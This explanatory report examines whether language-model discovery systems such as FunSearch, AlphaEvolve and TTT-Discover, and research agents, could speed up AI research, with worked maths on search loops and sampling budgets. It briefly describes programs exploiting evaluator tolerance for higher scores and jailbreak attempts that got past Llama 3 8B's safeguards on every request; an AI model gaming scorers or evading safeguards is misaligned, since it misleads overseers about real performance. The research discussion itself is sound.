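# Can language models that make discoveries speed up AI research? Evidence from test-time scaling and research agents

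## What does it mean for language models to speed up AI research?

AI research automation means shifting AI development work (coding, experiments, ideas and judgement) from people to AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. They are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to hold conversations, write programs and operate software. Because language models are built with software, a model that programs well can work on the software used to build its successor.

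In 1965, long before language models, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces today's debate to that passage. AI companies have since begun to delegate parts of their research to AI systems. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

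Some observers take such figures as a sign that full automation is near, and others see an ordinary extension of the software tools that programmers have long used. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

### The research cycle and its inputs

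Suppose a researcher has the idea that a language model might learn faster if its training starts with simple text and moves on to harder text. The researcher writes code to sort the text, then trains two small models on the same data, one in sorted order and one in random order. The researcher checks which model predicts unseen text better and whether the gap is wider than chance would produce, then decides whether to run a larger test, try a different idea or do something else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes similar stages and the chores within them, such as generating datasets, spreading a job over many machines and watching a long training run for signs of failure.

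Most rounds of the research cycle are routine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes AI progress as usually a matter of taking a system that works, scaling up some part of it, fixing what breaks and scaling again. Ideas that make the whole field more efficient are rare. Clark's examples in *Automating AI Research* are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each piece of text. He concludes that even uncreative AI systems could push the field forward, though more slowly than creative ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) raises an objection to its own evidence, that choosing what to work on matters more than all the repair work combined, and reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

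The cycle uses researchers' time, experiment compute, training compute and data. Experiment compute is the processor time for trial runs, such as training the two small models above. Training compute goes into the large run that produces the model a company releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds inference compute, the processing that AI systems need while they do research. A shortage of any one input can slow the whole cycle. If an AI system writes the sorting code in a minute instead of a day, the researcher still has to wait for both models to finish training.

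Researchers are scarce, and automation could in effect add more of them. Only thousands of people work on frontier research, according to GovAI, while a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can support.

### Agents, candidates and evaluators

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues over many steps towards a research goal. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using compute that cost about $18,000.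 The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and passed findings to one another, while people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

Computational research suits such agents unusually well. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research agents, points out that its materials are already digital, anyone can rerun them, and feedback is quick and explicit. But some parts of the research cycle are more automated than others. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on a language model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated 11 kinds of development work on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. Running experiments and deploying models reached level four, where AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level two, where AI follows a procedure that people specify.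 These ratings are the impressions of nine people on a single project, but they fit Anthropic's account of where its own staff still make the decisions.

A candidate is one proposed solution, such as a program, a construction, an equation or an idea. An evaluator is the program, experiment or judge that scores it. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes a set of correctness checks. Each rewritten version is a candidate, and the checks and a timer are the evaluator. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached an average speedup of about 52 times on this test. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

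Test-time compute, or the inference budget, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem. People measure it in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), model calls, hours or dollars. Writing twenty versions of a program takes about twenty times the test-time compute of writing one version of the same length.

### A better answer and a better system

An agent that finds a quicker way to route delivery vans has improved an algorithm outside itself, but it is no better at finding algorithms afterwards. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reserves the word "self" for cases in which the system works on itself and its improved version takes part in the next round.

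The same article distinguishes a better answer from a lasting change. A model given an hour instead of a minute on a hard problem may well produce a better answer, but its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next task. The effect can last if the answer is itself an improvement to AI. For example, if the model finds a cheaper training method and engineers adopt it, the next model benefits.

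An intermediate case is a change to the harness, the code around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and controls what it tries next. A better harness improves results on later tasks without changing the model's weights. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (roughly, "How does AI teach itself?"; 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes a system by the startup Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years.

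Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved system does the next round of work. In its full form, the loop needs no human. A coding agent that fixes more bugs than last month's is more capable, but its improvement starts to become recursive if it rewrites its own tools and prompts in ways that make it better at the next rewrite.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently, and arguments about whether it "has begun" are often about what the term means. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines it much more narrowly. Its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 uses the term for full automation, with no human intervention.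 Salvaggio asks what the "self" is supposed to be. This is a reasonable question, because at present the thing that improves is a company's whole stock of models, code, data and staff.

### Counting the gains

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an algorithmic improvement reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model trained on sorted text reaches the same accuracy with half the compute, sorting has a multiplier of two.

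Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far:

effective compute = training compute × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If a company trains with ten times as much computation as before, and its new methods have a combined multiplier of three, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. These multipliers compound over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They define a match by GPT-2's error at predicting text, and caution that a fuller account would also cover practical abilities and how the savings change with model size.

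*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean a different quantity, the research work that a stock of computers can supply by running AI researchers.

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance effectively speeds up researchers' work. When Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Language models can speed up research this way even if their discoveries turn out to matter little. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, while a person would have needed two or three days. This saved research time, although nobody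 learned anything new about AI from it.

### Why the speed matters

AISI's primer gives governments two reasons to care about the pace of research. Faster research could bring forward dual-use capabilities, which have both useful and harmful applications, such as cyberattacks or the misuse of biology. It could also get ahead of the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks, and developing and testing safeguards. AISI had already written in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. Institutions do not speed up along with the models, and Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years. Faster research also makes forecasting harder, because most forecasts extend a past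 rate of progress. If that rate doubles, a development that looked three years away arrives in eighteen months. Clark puts the chance that AI research runs with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a forecast that depends heavily on how much current systems speed up the development of later ones. AISI is more cautious about how far and how fast automation will go, and allows that progress could slow down as well as speed up. CSET adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

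### Four claims

The argument that discovery by language models will accelerate AI runs through four claims:

1. Research agents can find new results.
2. A larger inference budget finds more of them.
3. Some of these results improve the training or the running of AI models.
4. The improvements are large enough to change the overall pace of AI progress.

Agents might find new results but gain little from a larger budget. A model may try its few good ideas about ordering training text and then make a thousand more attempts that only vary them. Or the evaluator may be too crude to tell good candidates from mediocre ones, so generating more of them doesn't help.

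A larger budget might also keep producing discoveries, but in fields that don't speed up AI research. Automated search works best where results are easy to check, above all in mathematics and programming, and Clark concedes that these could be exceptions. A new theorem about prime numbers does not change the cost of training a model. Results about AI can also fail to speed up research if they hold only at the small scale that agents have the budget to test. In Anthropic's safety project, for example, the method that closed 97% of the gap did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

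Making one step of research much faster can have only a small effect on the whole cycle. Suppose a step takes 10 hours of a 100-hour research cycle, and an agent makes it 52 times faster. The cycle then takes a little over 90 hours, a gain in speed of about 11%. Making the step instantaneous would barely improve on that, because the other steps still take 90 hours. Returns can also diminish as the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at the wider range of work that the economy pays for. By their rough calculation, the feedback is so far too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. A substantial speed-up could still be under way already. The research organisation METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate,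 according to a summary of its assessment in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

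## How does a language-model discovery system work?

A discovery system runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a candidate, an evaluator scores it, and the harness uses the scores to build the next prompt. The loop can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks at a result. The candidate is usually a program, even when people want a shape or a number from it, because a computer can run a program and check the output.

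### The loop, step by step

Several discovery systems use the same test problem, which is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size, but they can't overlap or stick out of the square. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the best sum known before these systems was 2.634.

People first write a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluator. The initial program can be crude. For instance, it might lay out 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and squeeze a 26th into one of the gaps. A gap has room for a radius of about 0.041, so the sum is about 2.541. The loop then runs as follows:

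```
archive = [initial program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose programs from the archive
    prompt    = problem statement + parent + examples + their scores
    reply     = language_model(prompt)
    candidate = parent with the edits from reply
    score     = evaluator(candidate)
    add candidate and score to the archive
return the best program in the archive
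```

The prompt contains the program to improve (the parent), a few other programs that did well, and often some advice. *SeaEvo* (2026) prints its full instructions for the circle problem. They tell the model that it is an expert in circle packing and that the score to beat is 2.635, an earlier system's result. They also include hints, for example that the densest regions often follow hexagonal patterns and that a perfectly symmetric layout may not be best in a square.

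The model replies with new code or with edits to the parent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses search-and-replace edits, in which the model copies out the lines to remove and writes their replacements (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In the circle problem, an edit might replace the square grid with staggered rows and add an optimiser that nudges the circles into better positions. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues report roughly similar programs in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). These start from a staggered or hexagonal layout, then adjust positions and radii with a standard method for optimising under constraints.

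The evaluator runs the program and receives 26 circles, each with a centre (x, y) and a radius r. It checks that every circle i lies inside the square:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

It also checks that the centres of each of the 325 pairs of circles are far enough apart:

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ

If every check passes, the score is the sum of the radii. Otherwise it is zero. For example, the small circle in the gap would overlap its four neighbours if an edit increased its radius from 0.041 to 0.05. The candidate would then score zero, however convincing the model's explanation was.

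Computers round numbers, so some versions of this evaluator accept tiny overlaps between circles. *ThetaEvolve* lists a tolerance of one millionth in OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve), one ten-millionth in a system called ShinkaEvolve, and none in AlphaEvolve. A program can raise its score slightly by letting circles overlap within the tolerance, which is a very mild scorer exploit (a high score earned without doing the task). Shrinking the circles slightly makes the packing valid again.

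The harness then stores the candidate in the archive, where it may become the parent in a later round. AlphaEvolve raised the record for 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.63586 this way, and ShinkaEvolve later reached 2.63598.

People also decide what kind of program the model should write. A candidate could be a list of the 78 coordinates and radii, a function that places the circles by a fixed recipe, or a program that searches for good positions when it runs. Novikov and colleagues suspect that recipes suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, because the recipes can then be short, and that search programs do better when the best solution is irregular.

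Circle packing is easy to state exactly, but many problems are not. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who worked for many months to find the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Ways to spend the budget

Suppose the budget covers 1,000 candidates. In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt 1,000 times and the harness keeps the best result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write each attempt as a separate draw aᵢ ~ π(· | d, s), where π is the model, d the problem description and s a starting solution. All the draws can run at the same time, but none can build on what the others found. If every prompt contains the best known packing as the starting solution, the model may keep polishing it and miss a very different layout. With no packing in the prompt, the model may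 find a promising layout but never get the chance to develop it.

Sequential refinement puts the whole budget into one chain. The model writes a packing, sees its score and any error message, revises it, and does this 1,000 times. Later candidates can become more intricate than anything the model would write in a single reply. But each revision depends on the previous score, so at ten minutes per evaluation the chain takes about a week. The model can also get stuck on an early design, such as square rows, and spend the rest of the budget on small adjustments to it.

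In tree search, the harness can go back to any earlier candidate and branch off from there. It needs a rule for choosing between a candidate that has already led to good results and one that it has barely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adapt a rule called PUCT from game-playing programs, and give each candidate s the priority

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached. P(s) is larger for candidates that rank high in the archive. T is the total number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number that began from s or its descendants, and c controls how much the rule favours less-explored candidates.

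For example, after 99 expansions, 30 attempts from packing A may have led to a best score of 2.630, and a single attempt from packing B to 2.600. If c · P(s) is 0.01 for both, A has a priority of about 2.633 and B about 2.650, so the next attempt starts from B even though A has led to the higher score.

Evolutionary search keeps an archive of good candidates and uses the model to edit or combine them. One program in the archive might have a good starting layout and another a good optimiser, and the model can write a third that uses both. Older evolutionary algorithms used hand-written rules to alter and mix programs. A language model can draw on its training in geometry and code, so its changes are more likely to make sense.

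An archive can fill up with near-copies of one early success, and designers have borrowed two remedies from older evolutionary methods. One divides the population into islands that evolve separately. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a version in which the harness periodically clears out the worst islands and refills them from the survivors. The other, an algorithm called MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by their traits and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as example traits. A short program that places circles in neat rows can then stay in the archive even if a long one scores higher, and the short program's idea may be useful later.

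Unlike these methods, test-time training changes the model itself. After each batch of attempts, it updates the model's weights so that the next attempts are more like the successful ones. The budget therefore has to cover training as well as writing and testing candidates.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, established the basic loop. Language models often produce plausible but false statements, so Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues paired the model with an evaluator to filter out wrong ideas before anyone relied on them (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023).

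One test was the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four attributes, and each attribute has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, on every attribute, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set. The answer is 20 for four attributes but unknown for eight, where there are 6,561 cards.

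The blog post *AI for Scientific Discovery* explains how FunSearch raised the size of the largest known collection of eight-attribute cards containing no set from 496 to 512. The model wrote only a short function that gave each card a priority. A fixed program then went through the cards in order of priority and added each one to the collection unless it would complete a set. Every function therefore produced a valid collection, and the function's score was the size of that collection.

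### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the loop to much larger programs. It can edit whole files with hundreds of lines in any programming language, while FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. Its results also improve with better language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

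The user marks which parts of the code may change, and two models write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so the system can try many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one. The prompt can include equations or research papers. The models can also propose changes to their own instructions, which the harness evolves in a separate archive.

AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on each candidate first and harder tests only on the promising ones. It needs relatively few candidates, so it can use about 100 hours of computing time to evaluate each one, spread over many machines to shorten the wait. It can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results on a score even when it is the only one users care about. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores also differ in structure, which gives the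 model more varied examples.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592. For many problems, the candidates were search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs made large gains from a rough start, and later ones were better at making small refinements.

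AlphaEvolve also searched for ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. Of 54 combinations of sizes, it improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. For two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the previous best, which follows from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

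AlphaEvolve's results inside Google are more directly relevant to AI development. One involves a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip, so engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve evolved a better rule. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes engineers had collected from actual use. The other half served as a final test.

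The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23), so a 1% overall saving implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. The improvement is equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.01.

It also saved labour. Novikov and colleagues write that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering work, although Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

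AlphaEvolve produced three other improvements at Google:

- A short formula for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. Google had been running it for over a year when it announced AlphaEvolve.
- An edit to the design of a TPU, Google's own AI chip, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Other design software caught the same redundancy independently at a later stage.
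- Changes to compiler-generated code made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, 32% faster.

Gemini models wrote the edits that made Gemini's training cheaper, a small case of AI improving AI, though people chose the kernel and built the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate, and estimate that it takes months for such an improvement to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

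### TTT-Discover

AlphaEvolve's models can learn from earlier attempts only by reading about them in the prompt. TTT-Discover, which researchers from Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions released in January 2026, trains the model on its attempts at a single problem. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

A run has 50 steps and produces 25,600 candidate solutions. At each step, the PUCT rule picks eight starting solutions and the model writes 64 candidates from each. The evaluator scores all 512, and the system then updates the model once. To keep the cost down, it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

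Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They estimated that a run costs about $500, assuming the model writes an average of 16,000 tokens per candidate. At that average, the model writes about 410 million tokens of reasoning and code for one problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, E[R]. This makes sense for a chatbot, which has to serve many users reliably. A discovery run needs only one excellent candidate, and the quality of the others doesn't matter. Training for a high average can push the model towards safe solutions and away from risky ones that might set a record. TTT-Discover instead maximises what Yuksekgonul and colleagues call an entropic objective:

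J = log E[exp(βR)]

The exponential makes high scores count for much more than moderate ones, and a larger β strengthens the effect. In the circle problem, suppose a consistent model always produces packings that score 2.60, while a variable model scores 2.50 nine times out of ten and 2.64 once. The consistent model has the higher average, 2.60 against 2.514, but only the variable one ever beats the old record of 2.634. With β = 100, J is 260 for the consistent model and about 261.7 for the variable one, so training favours the variable one.

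The same formula determines how much the model learns from each attempt. An attempt's weight is exp(βR) divided by the average of exp(βR) over the attempts from the same starting solution. In the bolder model's batch of ten, the packing that scores 2.64 has a weight of almost 10, and the other nine have weights close to 0.

Choosing β is difficult because a large value early in the run makes training unstable, while a small value late in the run gives too little weight to the tiny improvements that remain. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution and limits how far the weighting can shift the model at once. The PUCT rule similarly favours the best case, since Q(s) records the best score from a starting point, whereas earlier versions of the rule used the average.

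Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted. The main results were:

| Problem | Better score | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
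| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.634 | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| TriMul kernel, Nvidia A100 chip | lower | 4,531 µs | – | 2,198 µs |
| TriMul kernel, Nvidia H100 chip | lower | 1,371 µs | – | 1,161 µs |
| MLA-Decode kernel, AMD MI300X chip | lower | 1,654 µs | – | 1,669 µs |
| AtCoder contest 39 (geometry) | higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (scheduling) | higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
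| Removing noise from single-cell data | higher | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

Erdős' 1955 problem splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and asks how evenly one can spread out the differences between numbers in one set and numbers in the other. A candidate answer is a list of heights that describes how densely one set fills each part of the range, and the evaluator computes the bound that follows from the list. AlphaEvolve found a symmetric list of 95 heights. TTT-Discover found an asymmetric list of 600, which improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the best human bound.

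The gains vary widely. On an A100 chip, TTT-Discover's kernel for TriMul, an operation from the protein-structure model AlphaFold, takes less than half as long as the best human entry. The evaluator had timed candidates only on H100 chips, so the speedup carried over to hardware not used in the search. In the geometry contest, the margin over the best human was about 0.01%, and the search had started from another AI system's program that would already have placed fifth. MLA-Decode is the only kernel in the table from a language model's own software, and TTT-Discover did not beat the best human version on any of the three machines tested.

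Outside experts confirmed several of the results but had reservations. The organisers of the kernel competition wrote that the winning code used much the same strategy as the best human entries but implemented it better. They warned that its use of lower-precision numbers was within the rules but could cause instability in full workloads. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT, cautioned that a better score for noise removal may not help anyone learn more biology.

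The model's added weights serve only the problem at hand, so the next problem needs a new run of its own.

### What the tasks have in common

In all of these tasks, a machine can score the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any candidate that scores higher than the best known one, so a problem without a score can't have discoveries. Their method also needs scores that rise gradually, because an evaluator that only reports success or failure gives the model no useful feedback until a candidate succeeds.

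The evaluators are also fast and use little compute. TTT-Discover allowed each program two seconds per run in the programming contests, 400 seconds for the biological data and ten minutes for the mathematics. If each test took a day on one machine, 25,600 candidates would need 70 years of machine time.

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) contrast such tasks with science that depends on laboratory work or expensive simulations, where researchers can test only a small fraction of their ideas. Their system adds a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and how uncertain the prediction is. It then tests only the candidates that look promising or informative. In one application, it designed antibodies using 200 evaluations.

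People still have to build the evaluator. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). The service provides the models, the archive and the software that builds prompts, but according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, customers have to supply the evaluator.

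Some AI research fits these conditions well. For example, a computer can take just seconds to check a kernel's output and measure how fast the kernel runs. A new training method is harder to evaluate, because small trials can give misleading results and a full-scale run is far too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

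## How much more does a larger inference budget find?

Making thousands of attempts is worthwhile only if the later ones find something the earlier ones missed. Basic probability explains why they often do, and why each further gain tends to take several times as many attempts as the one before.

### Coverage on pass-or-fail problems

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

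coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers also call this pass@k. Coverage is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of k samples is correct.

If each attempt at a problem has a 0.001 probability of success, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 1,000 attempts about 63%, and 3,000 about 95%. If the probability is 0.0001, reaching 95% takes 30,000 attempts.

On a single problem, coverage climbs quickly once k approaches 1/p and then levels off near 100%. The average over many problems climbs much more slowly. Imagine a benchmark of five problems that the model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of attempts. Average coverage is then:

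| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 2% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 75% |

With each tenfold increase in attempts, roughly one more problem becomes solvable. Going from 10 to 100 attempts per problem takes 90 more attempts and adds 20 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more and adds the same 20 points.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this averaging produces a power law. Earlier studies had found that average coverage often follows

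−log(coverage) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Ten times as many attempts then divide that share by 10ᵇ. If b is 0.3, a tenfold budget only halves the number of unsolved problems.

The power law appears if very hard problems are common enough that the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had tried to get past models' safeguards. The attackers succeeded on every request to one model, Llama 3 8B, within the budget. There was no tail of very hard cases, and the curve improved faster than any power law.

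Researchers can also use this result to forecast what a larger budget would achieve, after estimating the spread of p from a modest number of attempts. In tests on synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computation than an equally accurate forecast made by extending the observed curve.

### The best of N on scored problems

Most discovery systems give each candidate a score, and only the highest score matters. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

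μ + σ · a(N)

where a(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Attempts N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(N) | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

The first 100 attempts raise the best score by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 9,900 add only 1.3 more. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approximates the total gain from N attempts as a(N) ≈ √(2 ln N), which makes the slow growth easy to see. The approximation is somewhat too high at these sizes, giving 3.0 for 100 attempts and 4.3 for 10,000.

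Suppose a model's packings in the circle-packing problem average 2.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected best of 100 is about 2.53, and the expected best of 10,000 is about 2.59. The old human record of 2.634 is 4.68 standard deviations above the mean, so about one packing in 700,000 would reach it. If a better model averaged 2.45 with the same spread, about one in 8,600 would. Raising the average by one standard deviation therefore increases the chance of reaching the record about as much as making 80 times as many attempts.

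Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues gave 12 long tasks to agents running Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with about 100 independent 12-hour runs per task. On a task that involves writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof, the mean score was 3.5 points and the standard deviation was 4.5. The formula predicts that the best of 100 runs would score about 15, but the actual best was 19. On an advertising problem, it predicts a best score of 107, though the maximum is 100. The prediction was too high because many runs failed badly, which raised the standard deviation without making excellent runs more likely.

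Gains slowed roughly as the formula predicts. The first 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents, depending on the task, compared with 74% for a normal distribution.

If one group makes 10,000 independent attempts and another makes 1,000, the best of all 11,000 is equally likely to be any of them, so it comes from the larger group 10 times out of 11. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, express this advantage as 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Every tenfold increase in independent attempts adds another 400 points. But Elo reflects only who wins, and at large budgets the winning margin may be tiny.

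### Repeated sampling in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurements of coverage. They tested language models on five sets of problems, from school mathematics to bugs in real software, and drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, or up to 250 for the software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

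Some much weaker models also improved a lot. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia, an older family of open models, solved none of them at any model size. Failing 10,000 times doesn't mean that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.03% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 10,000 about 5% of the time.

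Brown and colleagues also compared paying for more attempts with paying for a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. With equal computation, the smaller of two Llama models had higher coverage on one set of mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always did better on the programming contests.

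Within a model family, the coverage curves had roughly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, with stronger models' curves further to the left. On a given set of problems, switching to a stronger model therefore raised coverage about as much as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

The models in this study are far behind the frontier, but the same arithmetic applies. Coverage is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct sample. Without an automatic checker, the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving after a few hundred samples, sometimes sooner.

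### Dividing a budget between width and depth

A system that learns from its scores has to decide how many candidates to write before looking at the results. SimpleTES, a discovery system released in April 2026, gives its users direct control over this. Its code repository, WILL's *SimpleTES*, describes the budget as

N ≈ C × L × K

N is the number of evaluations, C the number of independent chains, L the number of rounds in each chain and K the number of candidates per round. After each round, a chain keeps the best of its K candidates and builds on it. With 1,600 evaluations, a user could run 4 chains of 10 rounds with 40 candidates per round, or 40 chains of 40 rounds with one candidate per round. Another setting controls which earlier results go into the model's prompt.

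*Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied SimpleTES to 21 problems in six domains, including chip kernels, quantum computing, data science and mathematics. It used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains this choice of models as a way to separate the effect of the search loop from that of a stronger model. The numbers of chains, rounds and candidates per round increased together.

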